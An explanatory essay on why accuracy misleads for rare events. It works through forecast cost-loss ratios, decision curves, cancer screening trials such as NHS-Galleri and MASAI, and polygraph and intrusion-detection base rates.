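If each correctly forecast tornado earns $10 and each false alarm loses $1, Finley's forecasts earn ($280 − $72) / 2,803, or about 7 cents each, while always forecasting "no tornado" earns nothing. The formula omits missed tornadoes because they leave people no worse off than if there had been no forecasts. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

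In an 1890 paper that Murphy also summarizes, Nichols joined the same argument by comparing the results of acting on official rain forecasts with those of acting on experience and the look of the sky. He also saw that the probability needed to justify a forecast should depend on the stakes. A probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary forecast of rain, because what matters "is not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance".

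Meteorologists later turned this into the cost-loss model, which Richardson traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström. The fruit grower above is an example. Protection costs C every time, and an event without protection causes a loss, L. The gain from protecting against a real event, B, is L − C, so B + C equals L and the threshold becomes C/L, the "cost-loss ratio". *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors arrived at the same framework independently, and that machine-learning researchers later rediscovered the graphs that meteorologists had drawn from it.

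Richardson applied the model to five-day forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in 24 hours. The forecasts were equally accurate for everyone, but their value depended on the user's cost-loss ratio. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got about 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 did no better than if they had ignored the forecasts.

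Probability forecasts help more people, because each user can apply their own threshold. Meteorologists usually make them by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and counting how many predict the event. In Richardson's example, the ensemble had value over a much wider range of cost-loss ratios than the single forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found the same with an AI system. For temperatures in a weather station's coldest tenth, the single forecast for the next day had value at cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.71, and the ensemble from 0.01 to 0.89. For unusually strong winds, the single forecast had value only from 0.08 to 0.28 and the ensemble only from 0.04 to 0.25, and a week ahead neither had any value.

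Richardson also collected estimates of real cost-loss ratios. The last column converts them to benefit-cost ratios.

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio | B/C |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting raisins while they dry | 0.03 | 32 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 19 to 49 |
| Loading extra aircraft fuel | 0.01 to 0.12 | 7 to 99 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |

None of these is close to 1, the benefit-cost ratio implied by judging a classifier on accuracy. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI system for ensemble forecasts, likewise focuses on cost-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather because these are the most typical in practice. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.03 would get no value from the system's single forecast of unusual cold but some value from its ensemble.

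The model assumes that users can put a number on every consequence and that they care only about their average long-run expense. But a grower who would go bankrupt after one lost harvest has good reason to spray even at probabilities below 10%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors rarely know B and C in dollars. Vickers and Elkin got around this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) by asking only for the threshold, which already contains the ratio. Their measure, net benefit, is Peirce's average profit divided by the profit from one true positive. For *N* patients and a threshold *t*,

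net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, which equal C/B. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Vickers and Elkin's example was prostate cancer surgery in which the surgeon must decide whether to remove the seminal vesicles as well, without knowing whether the cancer has reached them. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* explains that leaving them in risks a recurrence if the cancer has spread there, but sparing their tips helps the patient avoid long-term incontinence.

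A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against the threshold, which is on the horizontal axis. It has one line for each classifier, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody. The line for treating nobody is flat at zero. The line for treating everybody starts at the base rate, falls as the threshold rises, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. The highest line at a given threshold shows which option has the greatest net benefit there. Even so, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, mention a respected epidemiologist who said he had found no more than a couple of people in the world who could explain the curves.

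Their example concerns men with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has a high-grade cancer, the kind worth finding early. A follow-up test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% could help decide who needs a biopsy. I calculated the net benefits below from those rates, per 100 men.

| Threshold | False positives that cancel one cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy no one |
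|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

A net benefit of 3.0 means using the test is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The test finds four cancers and causes nine unnecessary biopsies, which at this threshold offset the benefit of finding one cancer. The test is less accurate than biopsying no one (85% versus 90%), but it is the best of the three choices for anyone with a threshold between about 7% and 31%. A man who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk would do better to have one without the test.

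Vickers and colleagues also include a statistical model that estimates each man's risk from several markers. It beats both constant rules at every threshold they plot above 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using it is as good as avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

These comparisons require the model's probabilities to be about right. If someone divided them all by ten, the men's ranking would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and go home. Forecasters can often correct such errors by checking how often the event followed each stated probability and replacing that probability with the observed frequency.

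A useful model can also lose its value for some people when its developer chooses one cutoff for everyone. Rousson and Zumbrunn built a model of death from coronary heart disease using data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. They turned it into a yes-or-no test with a cutoff at a predicted risk of 30.6%, which gave the highest Peirce score. The test worked well for people with thresholds near 30%. As the threshold moved away from 30%, the test's net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everybody or treating nobody, although the original model was useful for thresholds from about 15% to 50%.

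### How accuracy can rise while value falls

In 1987 Murphy and Ehrendorfer showed that a forecast can become more accurate and less valuable at the same time. Doswell and Brooks explain how in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (1998). If a weather service measures accuracy by the share of events it detects, it can improve its score by predicting the event more often, but users who suffer from false alarms will then be worse off.

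Ordinary accuracy can also rise while forecasts become less valuable. Suppose Finley had withdrawn the 50 of his 100 alarms he felt least sure of, and ten of those 50 had been right. He would have avoided 40 false alarms and missed ten more tornadoes. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.7%, but his forecasts would have become less valuable to anyone with a benefit-cost ratio above 4. At a ratio of 20, their gain over never warning would have fallen by a third, from 488 to 328.

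For a given base rate, describing a yes-or-no forecaster takes two numbers, such as sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Any single score trades one off against the other at a fixed rate, and a user who would trade them off differently may rank two forecasters differently. If sensitivity rises and the false-positive rate doesn't, no user is worse off. Users can disagree only when both rise or both fall, which happens whenever a forecaster becomes more or less willing to predict "yes".

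Doswell and Brooks give a more extreme example, which they admit is contrived, of a forecast service that is always wrong. Its accuracy is zero, but a customer who noticed this could do the opposite of whatever it advised and never make a mistake.

### When even the best classifier barely helps

So far the remedy for a misleading accuracy figure has been to weight errors by their actual costs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that for some problems this only confirms that a classifier is not worth using. They say a useful classifier must do appreciably better than a trivial rule, and that no classifier can do so when events are rare and not very costly.

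Drummond and Holte make their argument most fully in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*. Suppose each case produces one measurement, such as the vibration of an engine. The measurements follow one bell curve for faulty engines and another for sound ones. The curves overlap, so some faulty engines give the same measurement as sound ones, and no classifier can use it to tell them apart. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, works out the probability of a fault from each measurement and compares it with the threshold. Drummond and Holte asked how much of the cost of the better constant rule this classifier removes.

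In one example, the measurements from faulty and sound engines overlap just enough that the best classifier is right 90% of the time when the two kinds of engine are equally common and both errors cost the same. A constant rule, which gives every engine the same verdict, is right half the time, so the classifier removes 80% of that rule's cost. With ten sound engines for every faulty one, it removes only about half, and at 50 to 1 about a quarter. Extending the calculation to 1,000 to 1 gives about 4%. If the measurements overlap more, there is almost no gain by 20 to 1. The gain shrinks because, as faults become rarer, a measurement has to be more extreme to make a fault likely enough to act on, and few faulty engines produce such a measurement.

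Costs can make up for rarity, because a classifier's worth depends on the number of non-events per event divided by B/C. If there are 1,000 sound engines for every faulty one, but a missed fault is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best classifier again removes 80% of the cost. However, it catches 90% of the faulty engines by flagging 10% of the sound ones, which is about 111 false alarms for each fault it finds. Drummond and Holte advise accepting the false alarms in that situation and showing the cost calculation to users who complain.

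How far the result applies depends on how much the cases overlap. Drummond and Holte found that the gain shrinks faster if the curves have fatter tails than the bell curve, and more slowly if they have thinner ones. If some faulty engines produce measurements that no sound engine ever does, a classifier can catch those without false alarms, however rare they are. Drummond and Holte leave readers to judge how often real problems have the extremely large noise-free regions that would make the difficulty disappear. They tried a standard learning program on three public data sets, and on each it did worse than a constant rule once one class became rare enough. In the hepatitis data, this happened close to the actual base rate. They concede that some of this may be due to the program, and three small data sets can't show how much noise is typical.

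The paper also assumes that every missed event is equally serious. But someone searching an archive for a few good documents on a topic doesn't mind missing thousands of others. The paper cites a particle physics project that succeeded even though there were a million non-events for every event, because the physicists could ignore most of the events and keep only the clearest.

Vickers and colleagues write that, in standard decision theory, any increase in net benefit is worth having, whatever its size. But collecting the data and running the model take time and trouble, and they describe a way to subtract that from the net benefit. It starts from the number of patients you would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case. If that number is 50, you subtract 1/50 of a true positive, or 0.02, for each use of the test. The prostate test's net benefit at a 10% threshold would then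 fall from 0.03 to 0.01 per man. For a classifier that removes 4% of the cost of a constant rule, the subtraction can easily exceed the improvement.

### When the costs are unknown or in dispute

Judging a classifier by its accuracy sets the benefit-cost ratio to 1, which treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad. The usual objection to weighing errors differently is that their costs are unknown or disputed, which makes accuracy seem neutral. But someone who can't say whether a missed cancer is 4 or 40 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy can still be sure that the two aren't equally bad.

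A rough estimate of the ratio is often enough to decide. Finley's forecasts were worth using at any ratio from 2.6 to 117, so someone who puts the ratio at 5 and someone who puts it at 100 should both use them. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of their estimates fell outside that range.

People can also work out their thresholds without putting a price on anything. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Sometimes the threshold can be calculated from data on the treatment. If a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it, it does more good than harm only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%.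 If it prevents a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold drops to 5%.

For high-grade prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk of more than 20% before accepting a biopsy, and hard to justify wanting one at a risk below 2% or 3%. Their statistical model does better than biopsying everyone or no one throughout that range, so doctors can recommend it without knowing each patient's exact threshold. The simpler test is worse than biopsying everyone at thresholds below about 7%, so whether to use it depends on the patient. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* used a range of 10% to 40% for the same procedure. It counted any prostate cancer, including cancers that are less urgent to find, so B is smaller and the thresholds are higher.

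A range of thresholds needs its own justification, and researchers don't always give a good one. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil removal, which affects 0.8% to 3.5% of patients. It used thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because they were higher than the usual rate of bleeding. But a threshold should depend on the costs of acting and not acting, not on the base rate. One action the paper suggests is watching patients more closely. If that costs little and bleeding is dangerous, a sensible threshold might be 1%, and the model would then have to do better than watching every patient closely.

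Some disputes can't be settled with a range. Doswell and Brooks left deaths and injuries out of their proposals for valuing weather forecasts because they weren't prepared to say how society values a life. Tornado warnings are mainly meant to save lives, and a person who values lives highly enough could put B/C above 117 and conclude that Finley should have warned everyone every day. That conclusion holds only if the thousandth false alarm does no more harm than the first. If people stop taking shelter after a month of daily warnings, B falls toward zero, and the calculation must be redone with a smaller ratio.

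## Screening healthy people for disease

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that a correct alarm benefits the person who receives it. That is reasonable for frost and tornadoes but less safe for disease. The disease may be untreatable, treatment may work just as well once symptoms appear, or the patient may have a tumour that would never have caused trouble. Doctors face this problem mainly in screening, which means testing people without symptoms.

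Someone who calls a screening test accurate may mean that it detects most cases of the disease (sensitivity) or that most people who test positive have it (predictive value). NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?*, a page for the public about an English trial of a cancer blood test, lists both measures, along with how often the test gave a false alarm. But a person deciding whether to take a test wants to know whether people who get screened live longer or better than people who don't, and a test could do well on all three measures without helping anyone do either.

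### One round of breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial that reported its final results in January 2026, provides recent figures for mammography, or X-ray screening for breast cancer. Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. Some women whose mammograms look clear are diagnosed with cancer before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) uses the term "interval cancers" for these cases and for cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

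HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under standard screening. The medical reference service epocrates gives a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. If the 1.76 interval cancers are the 26.2% that screening missed, there were about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

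| Per 1,000 women | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

A recalled woman has about a one in four chance of having cancer. The radiologists' accuracy is 98.3%, one percentage point lower than the 99.3% they would get by telling every woman she was healthy. They raise 15 false alarms for every five cancers they find, so their readings are still better than doing nothing for anyone who thinks finding a cancer does more good than three false alarms do harm. But this comparison assumes that every woman whose cancer is found benefits, and some may not.

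### Overdiagnosis and lead-time bias

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Treatment can only harm an overdiagnosed patient, but she counts as a true positive because the biopsy does find cancer. Overdiagnosis therefore makes a test's sensitivity and predictive value look better.

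Lead time is how much sooner screening finds a disease than symptoms would have. Doctors measure survival from the date of diagnosis, so screening adds the lead time to a patient's measured survival even when it doesn't change the date of death, an effect called lead-time bias.

Suppose 100 people have a cancer that causes symptoms at age 71 and kills them at 74. Screening finds it at 68, but treatment makes no difference. Suppose screening also finds harmless tumours in 50 other people of the same age, all of whom live past 80.

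| | No screening | Screening finds the 100 cancers early | Screening also finds 50 harmless tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Alive five years after diagnosis | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Alive ten years after diagnosis | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Deaths from the cancer at 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Lead time alone takes five-year survival from nothing to 100%, and overdiagnosis then improves ten-year survival. Nobody has lived a day longer.

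Researchers can avoid both illusions by counting deaths among everyone in the study, diagnosed or not. They also need to assign screening at random, because people who volunteer for it tend to be healthier than those who don't. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* describes deaths from cancer as the established outcome for screening trials. However, researchers may have to wait many years for enough deaths to compare.

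### A blood test for many cancers

Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood. Galleri, a test made by the US company GRAIL, looks for chemical marks on those fragments that are typical of cancer, and predicts which part of the body the fragments came from. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PATHFINDER 2, a study of the test at 32 sites in the United States and Canada. The participants were 50 or older and had no suspected cancer. For 32,007 of them, the researchers could compare the test result with what doctors found over the next 12 months.

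| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 173 | 114 | 287 |
| Negative test | 267 | 31,453 | 31,720 |
| Total | 440 | 31,567 | 32,007 |

The test had a specificity of 99.64%, a sensitivity of 39.3% and a positive predictive value of 60.3%. A positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by about 109, which is exceptional for a screening test. But the test's accuracy was 98.8%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than if all 32,007 people had been told they didn't have cancer.

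The sensitivity is uncertain because nobody searched the participants with negative results for hidden tumours. Nabavizadeh and colleagues instead counted a miss whenever doctors diagnosed a cancer in one of these participants within the 12 months. Some of those cancers may not have existed on the day of the test, and other cancers that the test missed may have been diagnosed only later. The sensitivity also depends on the mix of cancers among the participants. It rises to 54.9% when breast and prostate cancers are excluded, and it is 69.8% for 12 types that cause two-thirds of US cancer deaths.

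A screening test is most useful if it finds cancers before they spread. Doctors grade the spread in stages, from I (small and still where it began) to IV (established in distant parts of the body). PATHFINDER 2 does not report the test's sensitivity for each stage. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* that a cancer can advance between the blood test and the diagnosis, which would bias the estimate. The available figures come from an earlier study of people already diagnosed with cancer. According to *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, the test in that study detected 17% of stage I cancers, 40% of stage II, 77% of stage III and 90% of stage IV, the hardest stage to cure.

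In PATHFINDER 2, 53% of the new cancers that the test found were at stage I or II. This does not by itself show that the test benefits patients, because a test that picked up many harmless early tumours would also produce a high percentage.

None of this conflicts with a specificity above 99%, because specificity describes only the test results in people without cancer. A flagged person with cancer benefits only if the cancer would have done harm, the test finds it sooner than symptoms would, and treatment works better when started earlier. Nabavizadeh and colleagues had no unscreened group for comparison, so they couldn't tell how often all three conditions were met.

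### The NHS-Galleri trial

A trial in England's National Health Service (NHS) did have such a group. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report it in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. Staff took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and invited them back for two more samples at yearly intervals. The laboratory tested samples from a randomly chosen group of participants and stored everyone else's. At first neither participants nor staff knew who was in which group. Nurses then contacted only the people with positive results and referred them for urgent investigation. GRAIL paid for the trial and worked with a Cancer Research UK trials unit on its design and analysis.

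The primary endpoint, the outcome researchers choose in advance as the main test of success, was the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer. The researchers had projected a fall of about 20%. They chose late-stage diagnoses because these show up sooner than deaths. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* notes that no screening trial had used this primary endpoint before, and that there is little experience for judging how much a given reduction matters.

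The trial did not meet its primary endpoint. Doctors diagnosed a stage III or IV cancer of the 12 types in 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the untested group. The rate was 3% higher with testing, with a 95% confidence interval running from 8% lower to 14% higher. Broken down by stage, the counts look less uniform. (They add up to slightly fewer late-stage cases because the researchers handled people with more than one cancer differently.)

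| Stage at diagnosis, 12 cancer types | Tested group | Untested group |
|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

The test's supporters point to the last row. University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* quotes an investigator who puts the fall in stage IV cancers at more than 20% and calls it clinically meaningful. For these 12 types, the stage IV rate was 22% lower in the second round and 26% lower in the third, but only 14% lower over the whole trial, with a confidence interval that just reaches no difference. Because the trial missed its primary endpoint, its plan also ruled out formal tests of the other outcomes. The fall is a good reason to keep following these people, but it is weaker evidence than the university's headline suggests.

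The extra stage III cancers could be good news if the test found them before they reached stage IV. The timing partly fits this explanation. Late-stage diagnoses were 19% more common with testing in the first round, when the test was finding cancers that had built up unnoticed, then 5% and 12% less common in the next two rounds. But chance could explain any one of those three differences.

Altogether, doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the untested group. Some of the 237 extra patients have cancers that would have been found later anyway, and others may have cancers that would never have been found. Sasieni and colleagues can't yet tell which are which. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because in earlier studies patients whose cancers the test could detect survived about as long as patients in general. But those were case-control studies of patients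 who already had a diagnosis, and the survival of such patients is a poor guide to what would happen to a tumour that only a blood test had found.

Longer follow-up should help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, which would leave a lasting gap between the groups, or only found early, in which case the untested group will catch up. The researchers also plan to test the stored blood of everyone in the untested group who got cancer. They can then compare how often people with a positive first sample are diagnosed with cancer when they are told the result and when they are not.

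Neal and colleagues report how the test itself performed in each round. The accuracy figures below follow from their counts.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 |
| Base rate of cancer | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Specificity | 99.56% | 99.60% | 99.50% |
| Predictive value | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% |
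| Accuracy | 98.56% | 98.51% | 98.38% |
| Accuracy of always saying "no cancer" | 98.40% | 98.51% | 98.46% |

By the third round the test gave 304 false alarms and found 257 cancers, so it was less accurate than answering "no" for everyone. The base rate hardly changed between rounds, and the predictive value fell mainly because sensitivity did. Sensitivity probably fell because the first round had already removed many of the cancers that are easiest to detect. A buyer who plans to take the test every year should therefore expect results closer to those in the third column than to those of PATHFINDER 2, which come from a single round.

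Some of the results counted as false alarms may have been correct. Of the 303 people with a false alarm in the first round, 54 (18%) were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, compared with about 3% of participants generally. In 44 of those 54 cases, the test had indicated the right part of the body. Counting all 54 as correct alarms would raise the first round's predictive value to about 66%.

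### AI-supported mammography

The MASAI researchers asked a narrower question than the NHS-Galleri team and got a clearer answer. All 105,934 women in the trial had mammograms, and the researchers randomized only how radiologists read them. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

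The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity* reports that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives, and did 44% less reading work. They found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, and both groups had about 15 false positives per 1,000. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive.

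AusDoc's headline presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% cut. HealthDay describes it as "noninferior", a more modest finding, meaning the researchers could rule out that the rate with AI was worse by more than a margin they had set beforehand.

The 29% may also overstate the benefit to women. Radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, the other 1.2 might have been found at the next screening, years later, or never, so not all these women necessarily gained from the earlier diagnosis. A country that already screens still has good reason to switch, because radiologists using AI did at least as well on all these measures with much less work. MASAI can't be used to decide whether to screen at all, because it had no unscreened group.

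### Why people disagree about screening

In September 2026 a panel of outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve Galleri. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that the panel voted 10 to 0 that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel objected to the words "early detection" because it thought the company had not shown that the test was effective for that. One surgeon who voted in favour said, "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one".

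Supporters of the test point out that a missed cancer can kill. Nabavizadeh and colleagues say that more than 70% of US cancer deaths are from types with no recommended screening, so for most of these patients the alternative is to wait for symptoms. Supporters add that the follow-up is usually minor. In PATHFINDER 2, 0.6% of the people tested had a biopsy or other invasive procedure after a positive result, and nine in ten of those procedures did not involve surgery. About half the people with false alarms had an invasive procedure. Four of them had surgery, and all four had benign growths. It took a median of 70 days to clear people who did not have cancer, but on average they reported no increase in anxiety. Mylynda Massart, a doctor who spoke for GRAIL at the FDA meeting, argued that patients "want options".

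The critics reply that small harms add up when many healthy people bear them. If ten million people took the test with the results seen in PATHFINDER 2, about 36,000 would have a false alarm. Another 83,000 would get a negative result and then a cancer diagnosis within the year. Vohnoutka reports in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that oncologists worry about unnecessary procedures and false reassurance. Diana Zuckerman of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research told the panel that people with a negative result may put off seeing a doctor when symptoms start. NHS-Galleri can't show whether she is right, because the nurses never told participants about negative results, which people who buy the test do receive.

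Much of the disagreement is over what share of patients with detected cancers live longer because the test found them, which nobody knows. In PATHFINDER 2, the test gave 114 false alarms and detected 173 cancers. If earlier detection helped all 173 patients, the test would be worth using for anyone who considers helping one patient at least as important as avoiding one false alarm. If it helped one in 20, helping a patient would have to be worth about 13 false alarms, and if it helped one in 100, about 66. Counting the harm to overdiagnosed patients would raise these figures. Many people would accept even 66 false alarms to save a life, but if the test helps nobody, no weighting of the errors can justify using it.

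The share of patients who benefit from having their cancer found this way is unknown, and it matters more because the test is expensive. The test usually costs $700 or more in the US, according to ABC News, and PATHFINDER 2 found one cancer for every 185 tests. That is about $130,000 per cancer found, before any follow-up. If one in 20 of those patients benefits, the cost is $2.6 million per person helped, which a health service could probably spend better elsewhere.

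Other differences are about values, and better data won't remove them. A person of 60 who can afford the test may prefer a small chance of an early cure to no chance, and may not mind a few weeks of scans. A government that invites millions of healthy people for screening has a stronger duty to show that screening does them more good than harm. People also differ on what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Members of an earlier panel that the FDA consulted about such tests were split on whether trials must show fewer cancer deaths (FDA, 2023). Requiring that evidence would delay a test that might be saving lives, while approving a test sooner risks years of screening that helps nobody.

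Sasieni and colleagues plan to compare cancer deaths in the two groups three and six years after the last visit. But the trial is too small to detect a reduction in deaths reliably, so the effect of screening on deaths may be uncertain even then.

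## Screening for rare wrongdoing: spies, intrusions and misuse of AI

The NHS-Galleri researchers could wait a year and count the cancers their test had missed. An agency that tests its staff for spies can't do this, because a spy who passes may go on spying for decades. The agency therefore can't measure its test's sensitivity and has to guess the base rate. It can be fairly sure only that the rate is very low, perhaps one in thousands. Criminal messages may be even rarer, at one in millions or less.

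Alarms are also hard to check. A biopsy usually settles whether a lump is cancer, but an investigation that finds nothing against a suspected spy could mean that the person is innocent or merely careful. Spies, hackers and cheating students, unlike tumours, can also learn how a test works and change what they do to evade it. When they succeed, sensitivity falls while the false-alarm rate among innocent people stays the same, so a test that worked last year may have a lower predictive value this year.

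### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Some US agencies use it to screen employees. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an evidence review by a National Research Council expert committee, includes a hypothetical case of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. How many people fail depends on how strong a reaction counts as a sign of lying, so the committee gave results for two settings. The last three rows of the table below follow from its counts.

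| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies caught | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of passing everyone | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With the polygraph set to avoid false alarms, the result is right for 99.5% of employees, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The other setting catches eight spies, but 200 loyal employees fail for each one caught. The committee called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

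Testing might still seem justified if missing a spy is much worse than falsely accusing a loyal employee. The cautious setting is better than no test if catching a spy is worth more than about 20 false accusations. The sensitive setting catches six more spies than the cautious one but fails 1,559 more loyal employees, so it is the better choice if catching a spy is worth more than about 260 false accusations. A spy in a weapons laboratory might well do as much harm as 260 false accusations.

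But somebody then has to pick out the eight spies from the 1,606 people who failed. Doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests because they can follow up with a more accurate one, and the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. If each investigation took a week, one investigator would need about 32 years to investigate everyone who failed. That might be worthwhile if the investigations exposed the spies. If they didn't, managers might have to, in the words of the National Research Council, "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal people.

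Real results would probably be worse than those in the table, because the committee assumed a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The committee drew on 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents and most using mock crimes, so the people tested knew exactly what they were lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, and an honest employee may not be sure whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Real spies may also train themselves to control their reactions.

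The committee did think that polygraph tests could deter spies and prompt confessions. These benefits come from people's belief in the test, whether or not it works. The same belief can lead an agency to relax its other precautions, which is dangerous if most of the spies inside the agency have passed the test.

### Two intrusions among 100,000 events

Companies also use software to watch their computer logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) asked how good such software would have to be at a small site with a few dozen users. He assumed that the computers write a million log records a day and that an average intrusion affects ten of them. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which he assumed two are intrusions. He also assumed that the site has one security officer, who probably has other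 duties.

The table uses his assumptions to show what share of the officer's alarms would be real.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Predictive value if the software detects 70% of intrusions | Predictive value if it detects all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% | 67% |

Axelsson concluded that the software needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. As with medical tests, raising sensitivity helps much less than lowering this rate, because higher sensitivity doesn't remove any false alarms. He therefore advised buyers to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. Here, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 50 false alarms for every intrusion.

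Published tests suggested that many systems were far from this standard. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all those that worked by flagging anything unusual. Some others, which mostly looked for known attack patterns, came close. But the largest test used simulated network traffic, and the systems in it were much worse at detecting attacks their designers hadn't seen before.

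Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse as the base rate fell. Faster computers write more log records, and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly.

### A billion false alarms per plot

The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar calculation for government programs that search everyone's records for signs of terrorism. *Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier on Security, 2006) assumes a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, or about ten per American per day. Ten of the trillion are assumed to be signs of real plots. The system is assumed to wrongly flag 1% of innocent events and miss 0.1% of real ones, which Schneier considered unrealistically good. It would still raise ten billion false alarms a year, or a billion for every plot. Even if it wrongly flagged only one innocent event in a million, the police would have about 2,750 false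 alarms to investigate every day.

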